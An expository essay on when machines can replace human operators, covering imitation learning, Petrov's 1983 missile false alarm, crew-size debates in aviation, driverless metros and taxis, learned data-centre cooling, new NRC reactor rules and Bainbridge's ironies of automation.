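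Policies are hard to write down when people do useful things without noticing. Cummings describes self-driving mine trucks that followed their routes so exactly that they wore ruts in the roads, making the roads difficult for other vehicles to use. Engineers had to program some variation into the trucks' paths. Human drivers presumably vary their paths without trying, so nobody would have thought to list this as part of the job.

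The simulator used to train the Three Mile Island crew left out the combination of readings they later faced, so a machine trained on it would have been as unprepared as they were. Records of normal running also contain few emergencies for a machine to learn from, because good operators correct most problems before they become that serious.

Ashby's requirement of variety is that a controller must be able to act in enough different ways. At Three Mile Island, a controller connected only to the stuck relief valve could have diagnosed the fault perfectly but could not have stopped the leak, because that required closing a second valve.

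Complex machines also differ in how safely they can stop. A lift can halt and hold its position when its controller fails, but an airliner can't stop in mid-air. When ice caused false speed readings on Air France flight 447 in 2009, the autopilot disconnected and the pilots had to take over, which required skills that the autopilot normally made unnecessary. The aircraft crashed, and Cummings argues that the pilots lacked the knowledge and expertise to cope with the uncertainty. A reactor lies between the lift and the airliner. It can shut down within seconds, as the one at Three Mile Island did, but its core needs cooling long afterwards.

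Verification is also difficult, because it takes a lot of testing to show that serious failures are rare. If a controller fails at a constant rate *r* per hour, the chance that it survives *t* hours of testing without a failure is exp(−*r* · *t*). For 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below *r*, this chance must be no more than 0.05, so *t* must be at least about 3/*r*. Showing that a controller fails less than once in a million hours would take three million hours without a failure, or about 340 years on a single machine. Testers can run many copies at once or use a simulator, but a simulator only covers the situations that someone put into it. An engineer can instead prove a good deal mathematically about a short formula such as the cruise control rule, but this is much harder for a large neural network.

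Nobody tests human operators to that standard either. But a human operator can explain afterwards, though perhaps not accurately, what she saw and why she acted, and she can lose her licence. If a machine replaces her, a designer, an owner or a regulator has to accept responsibility for what it does.

Fitts and his colleagues suggested having machines monitor people, which avoids some of these difficulties. A machine could, for example, prevent a controller from assigning two aircraft to the same block of airspace. It would need only a policy for detecting forbidden actions, which is usually far simpler than the policy for running the traffic.

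### Writing down what a person does

Engineers have managed to write down a human control policy for at least one kind of task. In the 1950s and 1960s, the American engineer Duane McRuer and his colleagues studied people who used a stick to keep a moving mark on target. The display showed only the error, the gap between the mark and its target, and the target moved unpredictably. The researchers varied how the machine responded to the stick, and people changed their behaviour to suit:

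| What the stick controls | What the person learns to do |
|---|---|
| The mark's position | Keep moving the stick, faster when the error is larger |
| The mark's speed | Move the stick in proportion to the error |
| The mark's acceleration | Respond mostly to how fast the error is changing |

Despite these differences, the person and the machine together behaved in nearly the same way every time. McRuer's crossover model describes the combination as

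*Y*ₚ · *Y*ₘ ≈ ω₀ · exp(−*j*ωτ) / (*j*ω)

where *Y*ₚ describes how the person turns the error into stick movements, and *Y*ₘ how the machine turns those into movements of the mark. The frequency of the movement is ω, *j* is the square root of −1, and τ is a delay that includes the person's reaction time. The crossover frequency, ω₀, measures how strongly the pair respond to an error. The formula holds for frequencies near ω₀, which matter most for stability.

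In terms of time, the formula means that the mark moves towards its target at a speed proportional to the error a moment earlier:

speed of the mark now = ω₀ · (error τ seconds ago)

Suppose ω₀ is 4 per second and τ is 0.2 seconds. An error of 5 millimetres then makes the mark move at 20 millimetres a second, starting 0.2 seconds later. The delay limits how strongly the person can respond, because by the time she corrects an error, it has changed. The loop is stable only if ω₀ · τ is below π/2, or about 1.57. Here it is 0.8, but if she responded twice as strongly, it would be 1.6, and her corrections would make the mark swing back and forth more and more widely.

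This is about as close as anyone has come to the mathematical model that Fitts had in mind, and a device could follow it easily. But an engineer who wanted good tracking would leave out the human delay. The cruise control rule, for example, did not come from studying how drivers use the accelerator. A replacement needs a policy at least as good as the operator's, but that policy may be quite different.

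The model also leaves out much of what the person contributes. It describes how she behaves once she has adapted to each machine, but not how she adapts, so a device with the policy for one row of the table would perform badly on the machines in the other rows. Some of her movements don't follow the formula, and engineers treat these as noise. The task is also very narrow, since she never has to decide what the target should be or whether to believe the display.

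### Learning from recorded operators

When nobody can write the policy down, a program may be able to learn it from recordings. *Learning to Fly* (1992), by Claude Sammut and colleagues, was an early demonstration. Three people each flew the same route 30 times in a simulator, while a computer logged the instrument readings and every control movement. The researchers divided the flight into seven stages, from take-off to landing. For each stage, a learning program produced separate rules for the elevators, ailerons, throttle and flaps. The rules were decision trees, which choose an action by checking a series of conditions, such as whether the altitude is above a certain value.

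The resulting autopilot could take off, fly the route and land. It sometimes flew more smoothly than the person it had learned from, because the program discarded many of the occasional slips in the recordings. People react after a delay, so the researchers had to match each action with the readings from slightly earlier. They also kept each pilot's data separate, because a mixture of two flying styles may not work.

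A machine that learns by copying good operators gets little chance to learn how to recover from mistakes. Dean Pomerleau met this problem at Carnegie Mellon University around 1990, when he trained a neural network to steer a van from camera images. A good driver stays near the middle of the lane, so the recordings contained almost no examples of getting back to it. Once the network drifted, it received images unlike those it had learned from, made larger mistakes and drifted further. To address this, Pomerleau shifted the recorded images sideways, as if the van had strayed, and paired them with the steering needed to return.

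Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell worked out in 2010 how bad this can get. Suppose a task has *T* steps, each step that goes wrong adds at most 1 to the total loss, and the copy makes a mistake with probability ε at each step while it is in situations the expert would meet. In the worst case, the first mistake takes the copy somewhere unfamiliar and every later step goes wrong too. The chance of making any mistake is roughly ε · *T*. Since the first mistake can come at any step, it spoils about half the steps on average, so the expected loss is about ε · *T*²/2. Ross and Bagnell's bound on the extra loss is slightly looser, at ε · *T*².

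With Geoffrey Gordon, they proposed a remedy in 2011 called DAgger, short for dataset aggregation. The copy runs the task itself, and the expert says what she would have done in the situations it reaches, including those that it got into by mistake. The program adds her answers to its data, trains again and repeats the process. The extra cost then grows only as *u* · ε · *T*, apart from a term that does not depend on the length of the task. The constant *u* measures how much one mistake costs if the expert takes over straight afterwards. With an error rate of 0.0001, the two terms compare as follows:

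| Steps in the task *T* | Copying alone, ε · *T*² | With corrective training, *u* · ε · *T* |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 0.01 · *u* |
| 1,000 | 100 | 0.1 · *u* |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 1 · *u* |

In a task of 1,000 steps, a copy that errs once in 10,000 steps could therefore lose as many as 100 steps. At 10,000 steps, the bound for copying alone equals the length of the task, so it guarantees nothing. The comparison is imperfect because after corrective training ε refers to mistakes in the situations that the copy itself meets, where a low rate is harder to achieve. The constant also depends on the plant, and is small where an expert can easily undo a mistake and very large where one mistake causes irreparable damage.

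With corrective training, the learner in a racing video game eventually stopped falling off the track, whereas more recordings of a person driving had hardly helped. This training is dangerous in a real plant because the unfinished controller has to make mistakes for the expert to correct. A simulator avoids the danger if it accurately reproduces the mistakes and their consequences.

Later theory has qualified this result in both directions. Dylan Foster and colleagues showed in 2024 that, with a suitable way of measuring errors during training, the amount of expert data a copy needs need not grow with the length of the task, provided that the total penalty a run can incur stays within limits. In 2025 Max Simchowitz and colleagues found that when actions are continuous, such as steering angles, the error of some common kinds of learner can grow exponentially with the length of the task, even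 if the system being controlled is stable.

Practical work has moved towards mixing demonstrations with correction and practice. In 2025 the American company Physical Intelligence described a robot controller that learned first from demonstrations and then from its own attempts, with people taking over when it went wrong. The company reported that this more than doubled the robot's output on some of the hardest tasks. Controllers can also learn with no operator to copy. In 2022 Jonas Degrave and colleagues at DeepMind and the Swiss Plasma Center trained one by trial and error in a simulator. It then shaped the hot plasma in an experimental fusion reactor by adjusting 19 magnetic coils thousands of times a second, which no person could have demonstrated at that speed. Its designers still had to specify what counted as a good plasma, which recordings of an operator would have shown implicitly.

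### Stanislav Petrov and the missile warning

A Soviet officer's decision in 1983 tests most of these conditions. Shortly after midnight on 26 September, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty in a bunker south of Moscow, checking warnings from satellites that watched American missile fields. The system reported one launch, then four more, and the computer rated the warning's reliability as "highest". He was under instructions to base his decision on the computer's readouts, but he telephoned army headquarters and reported a malfunction. When nothing had happened twenty-three minutes later, he knew he had been right. BBC's *Stanislav Petrov* (2013) gives his account of that night.

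Sunlight was the most likely cause of the false alarm. Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000) calculate in *False alarm, nuclear danger* that the satellite, the missile fields in Montana and the sun were in line when the alarm sounded. High clouds there could have reflected enough sunlight into the satellite's infrared sensors to resemble a missile's exhaust. A program that received only the satellite's data would have been prone to the same error.

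A device that followed Petrov's written instructions would presumably have passed the warning on, but some of his reasoning would have been easy to automate. He thought nobody would start a nuclear war with only five missiles. *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (Podvig, 2025) explains that the system already distinguished a single target from a group of targets and a massive launch. A programmer could have added a rule to discount warnings of small attacks. But such a rule rests on a belief about American strategy that no sensor could confirm, and an enemy who discovered the rule could exploit it.

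Petrov also knew that other observers had seen no missiles. According to Physics Today's *nuclear false alarm*, he trusted the ground radars more than the satellites, but the radars would have detected real missiles only some minutes later, so the lack of a radar detection was weak evidence at first. A machine could also compare satellite and radar reports. Podvig (1994) describes how Soviet designers intended the two systems to use different physical principles, so that a fault in one would not produce the same false alarm in the other. They never completed the radar network. Waiting for the radars would also have used up much of the extra warning time from the satellites, which were meant to extend the warning from about 15 minutes to about 30.

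His doubts about the equipment would have been much harder to automate. The warning had supposedly passed 28 or 29 separate checks, and he found that suspiciously smooth, though nothing on the display marked a perfect result as suspect. A program could not have learned this suspicion from recordings, because the Soviet Union had never recorded a real American attack. Every past warning had been false or part of an exercise, so a program that dismissed them all would have scored perfectly in training but would also have dismissed a real attack.

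Petrov's success is weaker evidence for human judgement than its fame suggests. He put the odds that the warning was false at 50-50 and was never completely sure. He had a civilian education, and he believed that his colleagues, who were professional soldiers, would have passed the warning on. If he was right about them, a machine that copied the typical officer on that shift would also have passed it on.

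The engineers responded by giving the system more data. Forden and colleagues report that, from the following year, a second satellite apparently watched the same missile fields from a different position, so that at least one of the two views would always be free of reflections. This made a repeat less likely, whoever was on duty.

The consequences of a mistake depended on what came after Petrov in the chain of command. The BBC calls a retaliatory strike almost certain in the political climate of the time, but Podvig describes a more cautious procedure. An alarm led to a conference call among the country's leaders, who could issue a preliminary command that made it physically possible to transmit a launch order. The military would then normally wait for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory before anyone gave the launch order. Soviet planners could afford to wait because they expected enough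 missiles to survive an attack. Chatham House accordingly credits Petrov with calming a situation that could have led to the preliminary command, which was well short of a launch. Waiting for explosions would have protected against a mistake by a machine as well as one by an officer.

After the incident, Petrov received a reprimand for mistakes in his logbook. He believed the investigators made him a scapegoat because that was easier than admitting that the equipment had gone into service too early. In the same decade, Soviet officials discussed having a reserve command post launch the missiles automatically once its sensors confirmed nuclear explosions and the loss of the leadership. Podvig reports that the idea did not win enough support among the leaders and that the system never operated this way. Even with the leadership gone, someone in the chain of command still had to assess the situation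 and decide whether to launch.

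## Where have machines replaced operators, and which conditions did they meet?

Soviet leaders kept people involved in deciding whether to launch missiles, an action nobody could have reversed. Owners of aircraft, trains and cooling plants have been more willing to remove an operator, usually where a mistake does less damage or where engineers could simplify the job first. Regulators often demanded evidence before approving the change.

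### The flight engineer

On the larger jets of the 1960s, a flight engineer sat behind the two pilots at a separate panel and managed the fuel, electrical power, hydraulics and cabin pressure. Smaller jets such as the Douglas DC-9 flew without one. The Boeing 737 was also certified for two pilots, but American pilots' unions opposed two-pilot crews, and according to Key.Aero's *How the 757 nearly became a three-crew airliner*, United Airlines had to fly it with three people until 1981.

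The dispute came to a head in August 1980, when the FAA certified the DC-9-80, a new version of the DC-9, for two pilots and the Air Line Pilots Association (ALPA) objected. After a deal averted a walkout, President Reagan gave three experts 120 days to judge whether two pilots were enough for that aircraft and the coming Boeing 757 and 767. Their *Report of the President's Task Force on Aircraft Crew Complement* (McLucas, Drinkwater and Leaf, 1981) set out both cases. ALPA argued that a third person relieves the pilots at busy moments, watches for other aircraft and can help if a pilot falls ill. Manufacturers and airlines replied that automation had removed most of the third person's work, and that someone with little to do gets bored and distracts the others.

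The task force had an unusual advantage, because both kinds of crew had been flying jets for more than 14 years. It compiled 230 accidents to American passenger jets between 1971 and 1980, of which investigators had attributed 74 at least partly to the crew:

| Accident rate | Two-person crews | Three-person crews |
|---|---|---|
| All accidents, per million departures | 2.86 | 6.28 |
| Crew-related, per million departures | 1.46 | 1.73 |
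| All accidents, per million hours | 3.09 | 3.47 |
| Crew-related, per million hours | 1.58 | 0.96 |

Three-person crews did better in the last row, and two-person crews did better in the others. Dividing the rates shows that the three-person aircraft averaged about 1.8 hours a flight and the two-person aircraft about 0.9, so counting by the hour makes the aircraft with longer flights look safer. Most accidents happen near airports, so departures are the better measure. Only the difference in the top row was statistically significant, and most of it came from turbulence injuries to passengers and crew on Boeing 747s.

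Other records were mixed. Two-person crews probably reported straying from their assigned altitude more often. When three-person crews noticed a converging aircraft in time to avoid it, the third member had seen it first in 37 per cent of cases, about the share expected if all three were equally watchful. Yet three-person crews reported more near-collisions per departure. McLucas and colleagues concluded that the safety records of two- and three-person crews were statistically indistinguishable, and that adding a third person to the DC-9-80, or to the 757 and 767 as designed, would not be justified on safety grounds.

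The task force also examined how Douglas had tested the DC-9-80. Company and FAA pilots flew it on typical airline routes while cameras recorded the cockpit. The flights included late changes of approach, equipment failures and a pilot pretending to be incapacitated. Analysts compared the time each task took with the time available. ALPA complained that this method could not measure mental workload and that ordinary airline pilots had not taken part. The task force accepted some of the criticisms but found no better established method.

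Two pilots became the normal crew for new airliners, although nobody had built a machine that behaved like a flight engineer. Boeing's case for two-pilot crews on the 757 and 767 was that simpler systems eliminated some of the engineer's tasks and computers took over others. ALPA maintained that the pilots had to do much of what remained. Some work also moved outside the cockpit. The task force advised the FAA to recruit people who could assess software, and airlines to train cabin crews to handle passengers' problems without calling the cockpit.

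### One pilot at the controls

ALPA now describes the two-person crew as tested and proven, and argues against a further cut in crew size in *Aviation's Safeguard*. European rules require two pilots at the controls of every jet airliner, and of any commercial aircraft with more than nine passenger seats. Manufacturers have proposed letting one pilot sleep during the cruise while the other flies alone. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) commissioned a study of whether this could be as safe as having two pilots at the controls. A possible later step is for a single pilot to fly from take-off to landing.

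*Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Rutten, Zon and Roelen, 2025) drew on a survey, interviews and two simulator studies, and concluded that nobody can yet show that flying with one pilot at the controls is as safe as flying with two. The autopilot already flies the aircraft in the cruise, so the main difficulties concerned what pilots do for each other. In a simulation study that the report cites, a pilot took about 90 seconds on average to notice that a colleague was incapacitated. A pilot may see sweating, closing eyes or illogical inputs, and can ask the colleague a question. Cameras and heart-rate sensors were less reliable, especially when the incapacity was partial. Software that looks for illogical inputs has few inputs to check in the cruise, when a healthy pilot may not touch the controls for a long time.

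Pilots also check each other's decisions. In one simulated failure, a pilot flying alone chose the wrong airport to divert to, and corrected the choice only after the second pilot returned and they worked through the decision together. A computer can check predictable steps, but Rutten and colleagues found no technical or procedural substitute for the other checks pilots make on each other.

The sleeping pilot is a poor backup in an emergency. Earlier research found that people can think less clearly for up to 35 minutes after waking, although the project's own small experiment found no effect on how crews performed. The experimental procedure barred the woken pilot from making decisions for 15 minutes, but most participants had trouble following this rule, particularly when the captain was the one waking up. The pilot flying alone may also need the toilet before the other returns, because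 the planned solo stretch lasted 150 minutes and healthy pilots go about every two hours.

The researchers could not show equal safety, which is a weaker finding than showing greater danger. Manufacturers had not given them details of planned systems, so the conclusion applies only to present cockpits. They also had no operating record comparable to the 19 million departures by two-person jets that reassured the 1981 task force. EASA now intends to see new monitoring and workload-reducing equipment proven in normal two-pilot flying before it considers removing a pilot. That would produce some of the missing evidence while a second pilot is still there to catch mistakes.

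### Emergency landing in light aircraft

Many smaller propeller aircraft fly with one pilot, and if that pilot collapses there may be nobody aboard who can land. Garmin, an American maker of aircraft electronics, developed Autoland for this situation. A passenger can activate it with a button, or it can activate itself. It selects an airport by weather, fuel and runway length, broadcasts its plan by radio, lands, and stops the aircraft on the runway. The FAA first certified it in 2020, for a single-engined Piper.

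Autoland's first reported use in a real emergency was on 20 December 2025, when a Beechcraft King Air flying from Aspen to an airport near Denver lost cabin pressure at about 23,000 feet and the system activated automatically. Both pilots were conscious, which was not quite the situation Autoland was designed for. According to FLYING's *Garmin Autoland Passes First Real-World Test*, they put on oxygen masks and, given the complicated conditions, chose to monitor the system rather than switch it off. The plane landed safely, with no injuries. It dated from 1984, and King Air Magazine reports that a workshop had added Autoland ten months earlier.

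The landing shows that the equipment can work outside a test, but a single success is weak evidence of how often it will. A system that worked only one time in twenty would still have a 5 per cent chance of producing the same record. Confidence in Autoland therefore rests mainly on the test flights and analysis behind its certification. Autoland also has to meet a lower standard than an airline pilot, because even a moderately reliable machine is a great improvement when nobody on board can fly. Nor does it have to share crowded airspace normally, because controllers move other traffic aside, as they would for any aircraft in distress.

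### Driverless metro lines

A metro driver starts the train, regulates its speed, stops it at the platform, works the doors and watches for people on the track. Engineers automated most of this long before they removed the driver. When London's Victoria line opened in 1968, its trains drove themselves between stations after the operator closed the doors and pressed the start buttons. The line still has operators, which suggests that speed control was easier to automate than the driver's other tasks.

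Running trains with no staff on board required changes to the stations and track. Lille opened a fully automatic metro in 1983 with glass walls along the platforms, fitted with doors that open only when a train is standing behind them. Paris added platform doors to its oldest line, which dates from 1900, and converted it to driverless running by the end of 2012 while trains kept carrying passengers. Nuremberg instead put sensors along the track at its stations to detect anyone who falls onto it. Platform doors keep people off the track, and Nuremberg's sensors only have to detect whether something is on it, so neither system has to recognise a person about to jump or stumble, as a good driver does.

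European railway engineers commonly require that a critical signalling function fail dangerously less than once in 100 million hours. Confirming that figure would take about 300 million hours of failure-free testing by the rule given earlier, or 34,000 years on one train, so they rely on analysis instead. For line 14 in Paris, which opened without drivers in 1998, programmers wrote the critical software in a mathematical notation called B and proved that the program did what its specification required. Such a proof is feasible because the specification requires only that trains stay apart, stay below the speed limit and keep their doors shut between stations.

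By 2018 the International Association of Public Transport had counted more than 1,000 kilometres of fully automatic metro in 42 cities. Serious accidents have been rare, but one in Yokohama in 2019 shows that proving the software correct does not guarantee that a train will carry out its commands. At a terminus, a broken wire kept the command to change direction from reaching a train's motors. The control equipment registered the change anyway because, like the valve light at Three Mile Island, it relied on the command rather than a measurement of what had happened. The train set off backwards into the buffers, injuring more than a dozen people.

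An operator on board cannot always prevent an accident when automation fails. In Washington in 2009, a track circuit failed to detect a stationary train, and the automatic control sent another train towards it at speed. The operator of the moving train applied the emergency brake too late to prevent a collision, and she and eight passengers died.

Driverless train lines still employ people. Controllers watch the whole line from one room, technicians maintain the doors and sensors, and roving staff walk to a stranded train and drive it by hand. Stopping a train is usually safe, but a train on fire should reach the next station first, so someone has to know whether to stop it immediately.

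### Driverless taxis and their remote assistants

A city cannot put glass walls along every street, so companies that run driverless taxis have had to automate much more of the driver's judgement. They have relied on machine learning to do it. Waymo, a sister company of Google, opened a driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020 and has since expanded to other American cities.

Its researchers found that copying drivers was not enough. In *Imitation Is Not Enough* (2022), Yiren Lu and colleagues trained a driving policy on more than 100,000 miles of recorded city driving. It did well in ordinary traffic but poorly in rare, dangerous situations, as the theory of imitation described earlier predicts. Adding practice in simulation, with penalties for collisions and leaving the road, cut failures in the hardest scenarios by over 38 per cent. The cars also have detailed maps and laser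 sensors that no taxi driver uses.

The United States tests new drivers, but it does not test how a driverless car drives before the car goes on sale. California requires permits for driverless operation and a communication link between the car and remote staff, and since 2021 the federal road safety regulator has made companies report crashes. The main evidence on safety comes from cars already in use. Kristofer Kusano and colleagues at Waymo compared 56.7 million driverless miles, up to January 2025, with estimates for human drivers in the same cities. They found 85 per cent fewer crashes involving a serious injury, with an uncertainty range from 39 to 99 per cent. A study with the insurer Swiss Re, based on liability claims over 25 million miles, also produced results strongly in the cars' favour. Waymo took part in both studies, and the crash comparison depends on how many minor crashes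 human drivers leave unreported, though this affects the serious-injury figure much less. Deaths were too rare to compare. Americans suffer roughly one road death per 100 million miles, so driverless cars would have to travel about 300 million miles without a death to show even an equal rate.

A competitor, Cruise, had a worse record. In San Francisco in October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her in front of a Cruise taxi, which braked, struck her and stopped. The software then wrongly classified the collision as a side impact, so the car pulled over, a manoeuvre meant to make such a situation safe, and dragged her about 20 feet. The car had a safe condition to fall back on, but its software had to classify the situation correctly to choose it. A human driver would probably have got out to look. California suspended the company's permits, also accusing it of withholding information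 about the dragging, and its owner, General Motors, stopped funding the taxis a year later.

Part of the taxi driver's work has moved to remote assistants. When a Waymo car meets a confusing roadworks layout, it sends them a request with its camera images, and they answer it or suggest a path, but do not steer. One assistant can serve many cars as long as the requests arrive independently. If 1,000 cars each send one request every two hours and each answer takes 30 seconds, about four assistants are busy on average. If something causes every car to send a request every five minutes, that average rises to 100.

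Something similar happened on the day the King Air landed. A power cut darkened traffic lights across much of San Francisco, and Waymo's cars began to block junctions. The company said that the cars could treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes asked for confirmation first, and that a surge of these requests had caused delays. It suspended the service that evening. Taxi drivers would each have decided for themselves when to cross, some of them badly, without having to queue for confirmation.

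### A learned controller for cooling

Learned control is easier when nobody can walk in front of the machine, as in a data centre's cooling plant. The operators choose how many chillers and pumps to run and how cold to make the water, to keep the computers within their temperature limits with as little electricity as possible. The pieces of equipment interact with one another and with the weather in ways that simple rules capture poorly.

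In 2016 Google and its AI company DeepMind trained neural networks on the cooling plant's sensor records to predict how each setting would affect energy use. Operators who followed the networks' recommendations cut the energy used for cooling by up to 40 per cent. Two years later Google let the program change the settings itself. Every five minutes it took readings from thousands of sensors, predicted the effect of many combinations of settings, and chose the best one that met the safety limits. It rejected actions whose results it could not predict confidently. The local control system then checked the choice again, and operators could return to the older automatic rules at any time. The savings grew from 12 to about 30 per cent over several months as the program gathered data.

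The program used records made under existing control to learn how the plant responds. It then searched for settings itself rather than copying the operators, so its choices could differ from the usual ones. One operator said it had learned to take advantage of cold winter weather by making the water colder than normal.

Later trials brought smaller gains. Jerry Luo and colleagues reported in 2022 that a similar controller saved 9 and 13 per cent at two commercial sites. Meta instead trained its controller in a simulator of its data centres. In 2024 it reported that the supply fans used 20 per cent less energy and that water use fell by 4 per cent at the sites where it had introduced the method. These are the companies' own figures, and no outside regulator demanded a safety case. A cooling fault can cost a lot of money, but a large building warms slowly enough for the older rules or a person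 to take over. The fusion controller described earlier leaves no time for that, although the experiment can simply end. People still set the temperature limits, repair the pumps and decide what the program should minimise.

### Reactors that do not rely on operators

In March 2026 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) adopted Part 53, an optional set of rules for licensing new kinds of reactor, which took effect on 29 April. Under the older rules, the NRC authorises each reactor operator individually. Part 53 keeps that requirement for plants that depend on their operators in an accident, but drops it for plants classed as self-reliant-mitigation facilities.

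A plant qualifies only if its safety analysis does not rely on human action to control any of the accidents it covers. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Facility licensees for self-reliant-mitigation facilities* sets five criteria. The plant must meet its safety limits without such action, and a systematic risk assessment must confirm that it does. When the designers divide functions between people and equipment, they must assign no safety function to people. No important human action may be needed as an extra layer of defence. Finally, credible human errors, whether of action or omission, must not be able to disable the safety features.

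Three Mile Island would have failed that last test twice, because of the closed backup valves and the emergency water. A design can pass by relying on physics alone. For example, a small reactor might have a chain reaction that weakens as the fuel heats up, and a core that loses its remaining heat through the vessel wall to the surrounding air. Nobody then has to diagnose the fault in time, and a wrong diagnosis does little harm. Such a design removes most of the need for a control policy in an accident, rather than handing the policy to a computer.

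Operators remain at these plants, and only a qualified person may handle the controls. The plants can, however, use a "generally licensed reactor operator", whose licence comes with the job and lapses when the operator leaves, so the NRC does not issue it to a named individual. A generally licensed operator must supervise changes to the core, except at plants that refuel while running. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Facility licensee requirements* also lets an automatic system adjust the reactor's power to follow demand, provided that the system can block unsafe requests.

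One of the operator's remaining tasks is pure judgement, which is deciding whether to approve a departure from the licence conditions in an emergency. Staff may depart from them if public safety requires it and no permitted action would be enough, but only with an operator's prior approval. The NRC thus accepts designs that need no human action in any foreseen accident, but still keeps a person with authority to deal with unforeseen ones. The rules are too new for any plant licensed under them to have an operating record, so it is not yet known whether the designs will perform as analysed.

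### Copying the operator or changing the plant

The cases meet the conditions for replacement to different degrees:

| Case | Does the machine get the information? | Is there a good policy? | Are the situations familiar? | Can it act well enough? | Is there a safe fallback? | What evidence is there, and who answers for it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flight engineer removed | Yes | Yes, mostly fixed procedures | Mostly | Yes, with the pilots | Two pilots | 14 years of two-person jets; manufacturer, airline and FAA |
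| One pilot in the cruise | Not about the pilot's condition | Not for cross-checking | Not in unusual failures | Partly | A pilot who may be asleep | Equal safety not shown; EASA has not approved it |
| Emergency landing | Mostly | Yes | Mostly | Yes | None, but the alternative is worse | Certification and one real use; Garmin and FAA |
| Driverless metro | Yes, on a closed track | Yes, written down | Mostly | Yes | Usually stopping | Analysis, proof and decades of service; the railway |
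| Driverless taxi | Mostly | Learned | Not always, so assistants help | Mostly | Usually stopping | Crash records; the company |
| Data-centre cooling | Yes | Learned | Within set limits | Yes | The older rules | The owner's own trials; the owner |
| Self-reliant reactor | Hardly needed in an accident | Hardly needed in an accident | Only accidents that designers foresaw | By physical design | Shutdown and cooling without people | Analysis only so far; licensee and NRC |

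Most of these successes owed little to copying the operator. Metro designers kept people off the track, aircraft designers simplified the systems the flight engineer had managed, and the NRC's new rules favour reactors that stay safe without operators stepping in. The cooling program learned about the plant rather than its operators. Taxis come closest to imitation, because designers cannot rebuild the streets. They are also the case where the software needed practice beyond the recordings and still needs people to answer its queries.

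Redesign moves judgement from the person on duty to the people who decide beforehand what can go wrong, and their mistakes then affect every train or taxi of the same design. It also works best where one owner controls the surroundings, as when a metro company closes its track to the public. An airline cannot prevent a lone pilot from falling ill over the Atlantic.

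## What happens to understanding when a person only supervises the machine?

People still watch most of the machines that have taken over an operator's work. Controllers follow driverless trains from a central room, and airline pilots spend most of a flight supervising the autopilot. Designers usually assume that the automation will handle normal conditions and that the person will step in when it can't. Bainbridge (1983) argued in *Ironies of Automation* that this arrangement weakens the person's ability to step in, because people learn how a plant behaves, and keep track of what it is doing, mainly by controlling it.

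Bainbridge's paper is only five pages long and mostly argument, with examples from process plants and aircraft, but it remains influential. Almost thirty years later, *The ironies of automation... still going strong at 30?* (Baxter, Rooksby and colleagues, 2012) used case studies from three fields to look for places where the problems she described persist. She made at least five separate claims, and later evidence supports some better than others.

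### The tasks left over

Bainbridge saw two ironies in the attitude of designers who consider operators unreliable and try to eliminate them. First, designers make mistakes too, and these can be a major source of trouble once the plant is running. She gave no figures for this because the people who had collected them were reluctant to publish. Second, these designers still leave the operator every task they can't work out how to automate.

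When a plant is automated, the operator is left with tasks that nobody planned as a job. These tend to include watching the automation and taking over from it, usually when something is already wrong with the plant. The operator then needs more skill than on an ordinary day, but has had less practice than someone who controls the plant all the time.

The driverless metros and taxis described earlier fit the first half of this account, because their staff mainly deal with stranded trains and confusing roadworks. Bainbridge separately addressed whether people in such jobs lose the ability to do them, with one argument about skill and another about knowledge.

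### What fades without practice

An experienced process operator changes a plant's output with a few well-timed adjustments, and it moves smoothly to the target. A beginner overshoots, corrects too much and overshoots again. Bainbridge argued that an expert who has only monitored for a long time may come to control the plant like a beginner. If he then has to take over and the plant responds oddly, he can't easily tell whether it has a fault or he has misjudged his own action.

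She thought knowledge of how the plant behaves was just as vulnerable. People recall what they use often, and they learn how a process works by trying things and seeing the results. Trainees don't retain classroom theory without practical exercises, because they have nothing to connect it to.

Airline pilots are a good group to test this on, because most of them learned to fly by hand and then spent years supervising computers. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) put 16 airline pilots, who averaged nearly 18,000 flying hours each, in a Boeing 747-400 simulator. All had trained thoroughly at the start of their careers in flying on basic instruments and navigating by radio beacons. Only two said they still practised flying with the automation off, and none still practised navigating by beacons alone.

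The pilots had kept most of their manual skill. On arrival at the airport, pilots flying entirely by hand strayed more than 10 knots from the assigned speed in 7 cases out of 48, compared with 4 out of 48 on autopilot, and the difference was not statistically significant. An experiment published in 1971 found much the same in pilots who stopped flying for four months. Bainbridge seems to have been too pessimistic about manual control, at least for skills that people once learned well.

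Navigation without the flight computer went much worse. Only one of the 16 pilots completed the arrival, the approach and the climb away from the runway without a significant error. Seven misjudged the point at which a pilot who can't see the runway has to abandon the landing, and three descended below the minimum safe altitude for the approach. Nearly all of them could still operate the radio equipment, but they had trouble keeping track of where the aircraft was and what had to happen next, which Casner described to Inside Science as "flat-out intellectual work".

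One result supports Bainbridge's point about the tasks that automation leaves to people. Pilots climbing away from the runway missed 12 of 32 speed targets when they steered by hand and an automatic throttle controlled the engines, but only 2 of 32 when they controlled both themselves. They may have done worse with the automatic throttle because they did not fully understand how it would behave without the autopilot.

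The experiment had no comparison group of pilots who had never used automation, so it can't show how much of the weakness came from disuse. Casner and colleagues also asked the pilots roughly every two minutes what they were thinking about. The pilots were thinking about something other than the flight 20 per cent of the time when the flight computer navigated, and 5 per cent when they navigated themselves. Those whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors, with a correlation of 0.56. Mind-wandering may have let the skill decay, or weaker navigators may have let their minds wander more often.

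In the last test, the researchers blocked the sensors that measure airspeed, which made every speed reading in the cockpit wrong. All 16 pilots said something was wrong, and 15 worked out what it was. Yet 15 of the 16 followed the false readings until the stall warning went off. A wing stalls when it meets the air at too steep an angle to hold the aircraft up, and pilots recover by lowering the nose. Fourteen pilots lowered the nose at the first warning, but half of the group set off the warning at least four times before they had the aircraft under control, and one set it off 13 times.

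### Air France 447

The crew of Air France flight 447 had faced this fault five years earlier, when ice blocked their speed sensors. Their Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris at 35,000 feet on 1 June 2009, with 228 people on board. When the autopilot disconnected, the flight control system also switched to a mode that no longer prevented the pilots from stalling the aircraft. The captain was resting, so two co-pilots had to handle the failure.

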